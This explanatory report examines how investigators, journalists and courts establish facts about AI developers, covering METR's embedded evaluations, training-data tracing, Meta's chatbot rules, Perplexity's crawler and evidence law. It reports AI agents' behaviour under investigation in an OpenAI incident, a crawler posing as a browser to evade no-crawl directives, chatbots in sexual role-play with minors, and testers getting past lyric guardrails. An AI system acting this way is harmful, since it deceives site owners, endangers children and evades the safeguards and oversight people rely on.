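OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model, and OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model. Their remit excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's computers, and whether the company's safeguards and response had been adequate. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did during those 18 days, but it can't establish whether OpenAI's public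 statements about its safeguards were true.

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except in the places METR marked. The investigators acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

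A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The commenter wanted developers to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested a law requiring this for serious incidents. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and open the worst to independent investigation, or at least independent review.

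### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied six people with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

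A company with a right to redact can still remove most of the evidence. On 5 November METR published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and had held about 15 interviews. They concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

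METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers can see how much they have to take on trust, but they can't tell whether the hidden evidence would lead them to a higher or lower estimate of the acceleration.

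METR has also used its access to question a company's published assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that judgement about the threshold.

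OpenAI announced its own programme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most when the model is already in use, because customers may have to rely on the company's account in the meantime.

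A separate doubt arises when a company pays its evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

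METR does not take payment for these assessments, but critics question its independence on other grounds. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline an audit, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. These are good reasons for someone else to repeat METR's work, but they are not evidence that a particular finding is wrong.

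### Compelled and invited access compared

| Investigator | What it can see | Limits on publication | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, source code and weights, where the evaluation requires them | Must protect business secrets | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| FTC | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Keeps most material confidential unless it brings a case | Court order, then punishment for contempt |
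| METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No legal remedy under a regulator's powers |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal that it had | No legal remedy under a regulator's powers |

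The Commission has the legal power to see more than any invited evaluator can, but METR had spent weeks inside Anthropic before the Commission was reported to be preparing formal investigations. Employees may also talk more freely to an evaluator than to an official who can fine their company. However, a developer can decline to invite an evaluator back after an unwelcome report, but it cannot lawfully ignore a regulator.

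Invited evaluators have published more about closed AI models than regulators have. A regulator may compile a complete file and close the case without releasing it. Reports from METR, an invited evaluator, are incomplete but public, and a claimant can use them to work out which records to request.

### Could a court obtain an evaluator's records?

A confidentiality agreement between a developer and an evaluator does not by itself block a subpoena. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes measures such as codenames for unreleased models and strict limits on which staff can see those models' replies. These measures guard against leaks and would mean fewer people could testify, but a US court could still order METR to hand over what it has, probably under a protective order.

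METR could ask the court for the protection that some judges have given researchers. Microsoft subpoenaed two business professors, Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie, for their interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the subpoena. It compared the professors to journalists and noted that Microsoft could question Netscape's employees directly. A judge might similarly tell someone suing OpenAI to ask the company for the transcripts and METR's private report, since OpenAI has both. Notes that METR's staff made on Anthropic's equipment may also be within Anthropic's control.

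That reasoning would be weaker for records that only the evaluator has, such as internal drafts or notes on why it accepted a redaction. The prospect of a subpoena could make evaluators write less down and developers show them less. The European Commission may have a simpler route, because it can ask the developer for the unredacted report under Article 91 if it needs the report to check compliance.

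## How have journalists and insiders established facts?

Journalists cannot force a developer to answer questions, and developers seldom give them the access that METR has had. Journalists instead rely on datasets that anyone can download, documents from employees, server records and court files. Lawyers and officials then use journalists' articles to decide which records to demand.

### Tracing a training dataset

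When Sarah Silverman, Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta in July 2023, the public did not know for certain whether Meta had trained its LLaMA model on their books. Alex Reisner, a writer and programmer, found a download link for the Pile, a collection of training text from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. In The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023), he describes how he isolated the part labelled Books3, which held about 190,000 books as blocks of text without titles or authors. He wrote a program to find the ISBN, which identifies an edition, in each block, then looked up the numbers in an online database. This gave him more than 170,000 titles, including books by all three plaintiffs.

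Reisner could connect these books to LLaMA because Meta had named Books3 in its research paper on the model, whereas developers of closed models rarely name their datasets. Meta declined to comment. Bloomberg, which had also cited the dataset in a paper, confirmed by email that it had trained its first BloombergGPT model on Books3 and said it would not use the dataset for future versions. Meta's paper on Llama 2 mentioned neither the Pile nor Books3, so Reisner's list could not show whether Meta had used the same books again.

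Failing to find an author in a search of Books3 is weak evidence that a developer didn't use that author's work. Shawn Presser, who created Books3, had announced that it contained 196,640 books. By September 2023 Reisner had identified 191,000 titles, 183,000 of them with an author's name, according to beSpacific's *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech*, so a search by author would miss about 7% of the books. The developer may also have used a different collection.

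Reisner's first article also reported speculation about OpenAI's secret datasets, Books1 and Books2. People guessed from Books1's size that it came from Project Gutenberg, which publishes books that are mostly out of copyright. Some suspected that Books2 came from pirate libraries. Court records later showed that OpenAI had made both from the pirate library LibGen, so the guess about Books1 was wrong.

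In The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025), Reisner published a search tool for LibGen's catalogue of more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. A match there is weaker evidence of training than a match in Books3. Reisner copied the catalogue in January 2025, more than a year after Meta had used the library, and he warned that outsiders could not know which parts Meta or OpenAI had trained on.

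To link a match to a particular model, an author would have to show that LibGen had the book at the time, the developer copied that part of the library, the developer's filters kept the book, and the developer trained that model on it. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 80% per step, it is about 41%, which is too low for the civil standard of proof. The Decoder's *The Atlantic's new tool lets you check if your work was used* reports that OpenAI told Gizmodo that current versions of ChatGPT and its programming interface contain no LibGen material. An author's claim could therefore be true of GPT-3 but not of a later model.

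Reisner has since traced videos and music. Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025) explains that the YouTube datasets he examined usually lacked titles and channel names, but he could extract each video's unique identifier and look it up on the site. The Atlantic still warned users that developers might have left out individual videos, according to beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025).

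### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. One passage allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters presented its findings to Meta, which confirmed that the document was authentic, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a copy of the Reuters report.

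Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. He said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them, and acknowledged that it had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised. It also refused to share the updated document, so outsiders had to rely on Meta's account of the new rules.

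Meta's confirmation is strong evidence that these rules existed. Stone's explanation is harder to assess. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved it, as did its chief ethicist. They might have overlooked a few lines in 200 pages, but only drafts and messages could show whether they did. The rules also don't show how often chatbots talked to children this way. The Wall Street Journal's earlier report that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers is more direct evidence of their behaviour.

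Some officials described Meta's document inaccurately. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) refers to revelations that Meta had approved "sexualized roleplay with children as young as eight". The published passages allowed romantic role-play with children and let a chatbot praise an eight-year-old's body, but they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta could therefore dispute the official's wording without disputing the document.

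### Catching a crawler

Perplexity runs an AI search engine that reads web pages to answer users' questions. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors (crawlers) to stay away. In June 2024, WIRED and the developer Robb Knight reported that Perplexity was ignoring such requests. They had traced crawler visits back to a server whose address Perplexity had not disclosed. WIRED found that this server had visited websites owned by Condé Nast, WIRED's publisher, at least 822 times over three months.

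WIRED also asked Perplexity to summarise a test page that contained a single sentence. The page's server recorded no visit, and Perplexity made up a story about a girl in a magical forest. A chatbot's answer about a page therefore proves that it read the page only if the answer contains details it could not have guessed. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said WIRED misunderstood how Perplexity and the internet work. He later said the crawler WIRED had identified belonged to another company.

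Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects website traffic, ran a stronger test in 2025. It bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, put up robots.txt files forbidding all crawlers, and blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity publicly identifies. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity described their content in detail. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) attributes the visits to a crawler that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. When Cloudflare blocked that crawler too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer. In the same test, ChatGPT obeyed the robots.txt file.

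Perplexity replied that its agents fetch a page only when a user's request calls for it. The company also said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a cloud browser service it uses only occasionally, The Verge Today reports.

The first reply hardly challenges the test. Perplexity's detailed answers are good evidence that something had fetched the hidden pages for it, and the remaining dispute is whether robots.txt should apply to a tool acting for a user. The second reply matters more for Cloudflare's estimate that the disguised crawler made three to six million requests a day. Cloudflare identified this traffic with machine learning and network signals but published no error rate. If some of the requests came from BrowserBase's other customers, the estimate is too high, even though the test on the new domains was sound.

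Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for blocking crawlers. It also predicted that the crawler's behaviour would change once the findings were public, which would prevent others from repeating the test.

Reddit used a similar trap to support a lawsuit. In October 2025 it alleged that it had created a post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity had reproduced the post's contents within hours. If so, Perplexity probably got the post through Google's results. Perplexity called its approach "principled and responsible".

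### What reporters find in court files

Reisner learned about Meta's decisions from messages that a court unsealed in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which gave him information he could not get from the datasets. He quotes a research scientist who thought one licensing deal was "unreasonably expensive" and a manager who complained that suppliers took at least four weeks to deliver data. A director of engineering wrote that licensing even one book would undermine Meta's fair-use strategy. Meta declined to comment to The Atlantic on the messages.

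Such messages show what employees thought and proposed, but not always what the company did. One employee recommended removing files that were "clearly marked as pirated/stolen", and another discussed deleting lines that contained copyright notices. The Atlantic presents these as ways to hide what Meta was doing. That reading is natural for the first message, but deleting repeated notices can also be ordinary data cleaning. A court would want the cleaning code and testimony from the people who ran it.

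Redactions affect what reporters can write and when. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over child safety in December 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that passages of the complaint unredacted the following month showed Meta had known in 2020 and 2021 that adult strangers could contact children on Instagram.

In January 2026 the same case produced documents about chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. The headline is broader than the evidence, since Storyboard18 reports that Zuckerberg rejected tighter limits but still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers.

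Stone said that New Mexico had chosen documents selectively and misrepresented Meta's decisions. Reporters could not check this because they had only what the state had filed, while Meta had the rest. The same problem affects most stories based on court exhibits, since each side files the documents that help it.

### What insiders can tell

Former employees can describe work that left no public trace. Suchir Balaji, who spent nearly four years at OpenAI, helped gather and organise the internet data it used for GPT-4. In October 2024 he told The New York Times that he believed this use of data broke copyright law. OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use protected the practice.

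Balaji's account of the data came from his own work, and courts require that kind of first-hand knowledge from ordinary witnesses. Judges don't have to give any weight to his opinion on copyright law, and he could not have described models that OpenAI trained after he left. In November 2024 the Times's lawyers named him in a court filing as someone with relevant documents. He died later that month, and the San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. Lawyers can still ask OpenAI for his work files.

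Insiders may also pass on what colleagues told them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, said in June 2024 that he had been told Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the Times published the story, Microsoft confirmed that some had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

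Other second-hand stories turn out to be false. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. News outlets around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. A reporter who asked for the test records would probably have discovered the mistake.

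Confidentiality agreements discourage many people from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

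US law protects insiders who go to the authorities better than those who go to the press. A federal trade-secrets law gives immunity to someone who confidentially reports a suspected violation of the law to an official or a lawyer, but not to someone who gives the same information to a reporter. A California law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for handling the most serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Someone who only collects training data would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

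In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can extend to people who go public, for example if they first reported the problem to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action.

A court can also give insiders a way to report what they know. New Mexico asked for a monitor who could investigate Meta's systems, take confidential reports from its employees and publish findings for at least five years, according to Fortune (2026). Meta objected that the state's proposals would infringe parents' rights and free expression.

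### From article to lawsuit

Reisner's work soon appeared in complaints. In October 2023, former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee and other authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Huckabee, Kinnaman et al., 2023) cites Reisner's article as evidence that their books were in Books3. The plaintiffs could point to Meta's own paper for the first LLaMA, but they alleged only "upon information and belief" that Meta had used Books3 for Llama 2. Lawyers use that phrase for facts they suspect but cannot yet show. *Huckabee's AI Copyright Suit Against Bloomberg Moves Forward* (Hershberger, 2025) reports that the case against Bloomberg, which argues fair use, moved forward in November 2025.

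In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Bartz, Graeber and Johnson's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) cites the news outlet Proof News, to which an Anthropic spokesperson had confirmed that the company used the Pile for Claude. The plaintiffs inferred that Anthropic had also used Books3, one of the Pile's 22 parts. The inference was reasonable but not certain, because a developer can leave a part out. Discovery later showed that an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded Books3 separately.

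In its headline, Proof News also accused Apple of using "Swiped YouTube Videos" to train AI. The Pile contained subtitles, not the videos, and Apple said the model it had trained on them was for research and did not power AI features in any of its products.

Reuters's report on Meta's chatbot rules led to official action within a day. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) announced a Senate subcommittee investigation on 15 August. Because Reuters had published the title of the rules document, Senator Josh Hawley could request every draft and version by name. He also asked who had approved the changes and requested drafts of Meta's public statements about children's safety. Those drafts could help show whether Meta knew of problems that it did not disclose. Hawley made these requests without a subpoena. Ten days later, 44 attorneys general wrote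 to Meta and 12 other AI companies, and Quartz reports that they cited the revelations about Meta.

Details can change as a story moves into a legal case. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned products. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta the next month and repeatedly cited the article, according to Reuters' *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). But *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, from the US Virgin Islands Department of Justice, gives the revenue year as 2025. Meta called the allegations baseless and said it fights scams aggressively.

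A news article can help a complaint survive a motion to dismiss, but at trial it is usually hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that its contents are true. US courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot question the person who made the statement. The reporter could testify, but many states let journalists refuse to name their sources, so the person who supplied a leaked document may never testify.

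Claimants can often get the same fact in a form the court will accept. A company's own statements are admissible against it, but the claimant must still prove that the company made them, and a quotation in a newspaper may not be enough. Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a claimant ask the company to admit the fact. If Bloomberg admitted this way that it had trained BloombergGPT on Books3, that fact would be settled for that case unless the judge let the company withdraw the admission.

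If a document leaks, a claimant can request the original in discovery. A company can hardly deny that a file from its own records is genuine, and the court can treat what employees wrote for their jobs as the company's own statement. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* reports that New Mexico obtained the chatbot messages through discovery.

A claimant can still use an article, or a reporter's questions, to show that a company knew about an accusation, whether or not the accusation was true. Meta, for example, could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the passages about children after Reuters had asked about them.

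## When do judges accept evidence about a model, and what if it is missing?

A US court will usually let a user describe a conversation with a chatbot and show a saved copy. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model. The user needs only enough evidence for a jury to find the copy genuine. If the developer says the copy is fake, the output logs can usually show whether it is. The claimant normally needs an expert to tell the jury how often the model gives such replies or which books it was trained on.

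### The test for expert evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added "more likely than not" to the rule because, as Furman recounts, many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

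In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging whether a method is reliable, none of them decisive on its own. They include whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it.

Extraction does well on error rates when the match is long and distinctive. Membership inference does badly because outsiders can't measure its false positive rate on a closed model. A judge could still admit a membership test and leave its weaknesses to cross-examination, but would have good reason to exclude an expert who relied on it alone.

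A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an opposing expert should test how often a harmful reply occurs rather than try to reproduce a particular reply. Suppose the claimant's expert sends a prompt 100 times and gets three harmful replies. If the true rate is 3%, the developer's expert has about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful replies in another 100 attempts. If the true rate is 1%, which the first result does not rule out, that chance is about 37%. A second test with no harmful replies therefore doesn't refute the first. The claimant's expert should report the number of attempts and a range for the true rate, here about 0.6% to 8.5%.

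The expert should keep every prompt word for word, the full replies, the dates and the account settings so that others can repeat the test. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by authors, a magistrate judge rejected the argument that OpenAI could simply run its own tests. He thought OpenAI could not replicate the authors' tests without their exact prompts and settings, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2025).

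The expert must also have tested the right version. If a chatbot gave the disputed reply in 2024, a test of the 2026 model is weak evidence about that reply unless the expert can show that the two versions behave alike. Some developers' programming interfaces let users choose a dated version, so an expert can test the original model until the developer retires it.

### Proposed Rule 707

An expert who relies on an AI tool must satisfy Rule 702. The law is less clear when a party offers the tool's output without an expert. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

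Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such output. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the federal advisory committee on evidence rules, which Furman chairs, voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert.

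In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal but did not send it forward. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. Under a draft note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, which they might not have if the model is closed.

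The committee scheduled a symposium on the draft for October, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Before then, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

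The delay matters little to a claimant who offers a chatbot's reply only to prove that the chatbot gave it, because the reply is the event in dispute, not an opinion about it. Rule 707 would matter more if a party used one model to judge another model's output and called no expert to defend the method.

### Rulings on experts so far

No US court is publicly known to have admitted or excluded an extraction or membership test after a contested challenge under Rule 702. The closest dispute is in the authors' suit against Databricks and MosaicML over Books3, where the authors' expert prompted ChatGPT to judge whether a model had memorised works. The defendants say that parroting a chatbot does not make him an expert, according to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026). The authors reply that he is an expert in training and using language models and that his method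 easily meets the standard for admission, according to Mealey's *Authors* (2026). Judge Charles Breyer has moved the hearing to 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*.

The authors say the model memorised their styles as well as their works, and the two claims need different methods. Ordinary software can find word-for-word copying by comparing two texts, without using ChatGPT. Comparing styles takes judgement, so the expert would need to show how often ChatGPT's answers match those of people who have read the same passages. Even a reliable finding about style might not help much, because copyright does not protect a style as such.

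Judges sometimes rely on extraction results without a dispute over admissibility. In his June 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria noted that Meta's expert had used prompts designed to draw out training text but never got more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books from Llama.

Other rulings on experts have concerned money and markets. In 2024 a federal judge in Delaware admitted most of the expert testimony in an AI copyright suit. He excluded a defence expert who had calculated profits from simplified data and hypothetical income, according to Law360's *Expert Testimony In AI Copyright Suit Largely Admitted By Judge* (2024).

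On 6 October 2026 Judge Stein struck a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, an expert for the authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft. He also barred the plaintiffs from relying on "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", a paper by another of their experts, Tuhin Chakrabarty. Stein granted the motion "without opposition" after the plaintiffs had said they would no longer use the paper, so the ruling is not a finding that the research was unsound. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) adds that he did not address the defendants' claim that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the paper. The plaintiffs and the paper's writers denied this in sworn declarations.

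### A faulty citation in *Concord v. Anthropic*

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued over song lyrics, and Anthropic argues fair use. In spring 2025 the two sides disputed how many of Claude's prompts and replies Anthropic should hand over. The publishers wanted 25 million and Anthropic offered one million, supported by a declaration from its data scientist Olivia Chen.

At a hearing on 13 May, the publishers' lawyers said that an article Chen cited did not exist. Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, found that the article was real but that the citation gave the wrong title and authors. Its lawyers had asked Claude to format the citation, and a manual check had missed the error, which the firm called an honest mistake. Fortune (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the matter "a very serious and grave issue". The publishers asked her to throw out Chen's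 whole declaration.

Magistrate Judge van Keulen struck only the paragraph of Olivia Chen's declaration with the faulty citation, but found that the error undermined the whole declaration's credibility. She took this into account when she ordered Anthropic to produce five million records, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* reports that she had also thought the 25% margin of error Chen supported was probably "too large". Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so if one million records gave a 25% margin, five million would give about 11%.

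Neither side has since won a public ruling on the experts it plans to use at trial. In April 2026 the parties were briefing motions to exclude experts, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026).

### Must testers disclose their failures?

In *Tremblay*, the authors suing OpenAI attached some of ChatGPT's replies about their books to their complaint. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry Picking* (2024) recounts that OpenAI called the replies "cherry-picked" and asked for the account settings and the prompts that had not worked. The authors argued that the tests had work-product protection. In June 2024 the magistrate judge sided with OpenAI. He treated the failed tests as bare facts and held that the authors had given up protection by using the successful ones. Work-product protection later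 let the studios suing Midjourney keep their unused prompts private.

District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that order in August. She reasoned that because lawyers had written the prompts, the prompts revealed their thinking about how to question ChatGPT. Courts almost never order disclosure of lawyers' opinions.

A party can lose part of that protection, as the publishers did in *Concord*. They planned to argue that Claude's guardrails didn't work, partly because their investigators had obtained lyrics after Anthropic installed the guardrails. In autumn 2025 van Keulen ruled that this planned argument opened a small part of the investigation to scrutiny. The publishers had to disclose how many prompts had produced lyrics and how many had triggered a guardrail or otherwise failed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

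In December she went further and ordered the publishers to produce the prompts and replies themselves, "negative as well as positive". She wrote that the publishers had put the investigation at issue and that Anthropic needed the material for cross-examination, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025). The order covers tests that investigators and the publishers' own witnesses ran after the lawsuit began, but not prompts by lawyers or the investigation before the suit, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026).

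A claimant can therefore often keep failed tests private if lawyers ran them and used them only to prepare the case. The claimant risks losing that privacy by using the results to show how a safeguard performs. An expert who will testify can withhold even less, because federal rules require the expert's report to include the facts and data the expert considered. For example, an expert who ran 10,000 prompts could not properly report only the best ten.

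The number of failures can change what a success proves. Suppose investigators got Claude to produce lyrics with 40 prompts. If they tried 50 prompts in all, the guardrails stopped one in five, but if they tried 40,000, the guardrails stopped 99.9%. Each of the 40 replies might infringe copyright in either case, but only the first result would support a claim that the guardrails were largely useless against such prompts.

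The reason for each failure also matters, because a refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked, while invented lyrics suggest that the model may not have memorised the song. The count van Keulen ordered in the autumn combined refusals and invented lyrics, but Anthropic is now entitled to the replies and can separate them.

### When evidence is gone

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic data, which would include output logs and the weights of a retired model. The duty begins when a company should reasonably expect a lawsuit. The court can act if relevant data is then lost because the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it.

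The court's powers depend on why the data disappeared. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm, even if the company was only careless. The harshest measures require a finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. One of these is an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because it failed to keep or produce evidence.

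| What the court finds | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The company took reasonable steps, or someone can replace the data | Nothing under Rule 37(e) |
| The company failed to take reasonable steps and the loss harms its opponent | Award costs, allow more discovery, let the jury hear about the loss, or bar some of the company's evidence |
| The company meant to deprive its opponent of the data | Presume the data were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the company |
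| The company disobeyed a discovery order (Rule 37(b)) | Award costs, bar evidence or arguments, or treat disputed facts as established |

Courts in New York once allowed an adverse inference when evidence was lost through negligence. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court there confirmed that Rule 37(e) now requires intent for electronic data. Companies rarely record that they are deleting files to defeat a lawsuit, so claimants usually have to infer intent from timing. A deletion schedule that began years before the dispute suggests routine deletion. If staff changed the schedule after learning of the lawsuit, that would be much stronger evidence of intent.

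The news publishers rely on several of these powers in their sanctions motion against OpenAI. They invoke Rule 37(b) for alleged breaches of court orders and the milder part of Rule 37(e) to keep OpenAI from using the 20 million logs. They also seek a jury instruction that OpenAI deleted billions of logs, citing the intent provision of Rule 37(e). OpenAI denies misconduct. The publishers could win their costs without proving intent, but they would have to prove it to get a binding finding against OpenAI under Rule 37(e). Rule 37(b) could offer another route to such a finding if they proved that OpenAI disobeyed an order.

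The News Plaintiffs also wrote that the book authors intended to file their own spoliation motion over deleted book data. OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2 in mid-2022, about a year before authors began suing it, so for those datasets the book authors would have to show that OpenAI should already have expected litigation. Any remedy would cover only what the recovered versions still lack, and Stein's privilege ruling would make intent hard to prove.

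### Rules that shift the burden

Under Article 9 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the manufacturer can also seek relevant evidence from the claimant. If the manufacturer fails to disclose what the court ordered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. This applies even if nobody destroyed evidence, and the claimant does not have to prove that the company intended to hide anything.

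Article 10 also requires courts to presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

A further presumption may matter most for closed models. If a product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its cause, even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the unproven element is likely. The court must then presume it. Someone suing over a chatbot could rely on conversations and test results without explaining how the weights produced a reply. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

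The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so older models remain under the old rules. An older model may come under the new rules if its developer substantially changes it after that date. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and some loss of data, but not copyright infringement.

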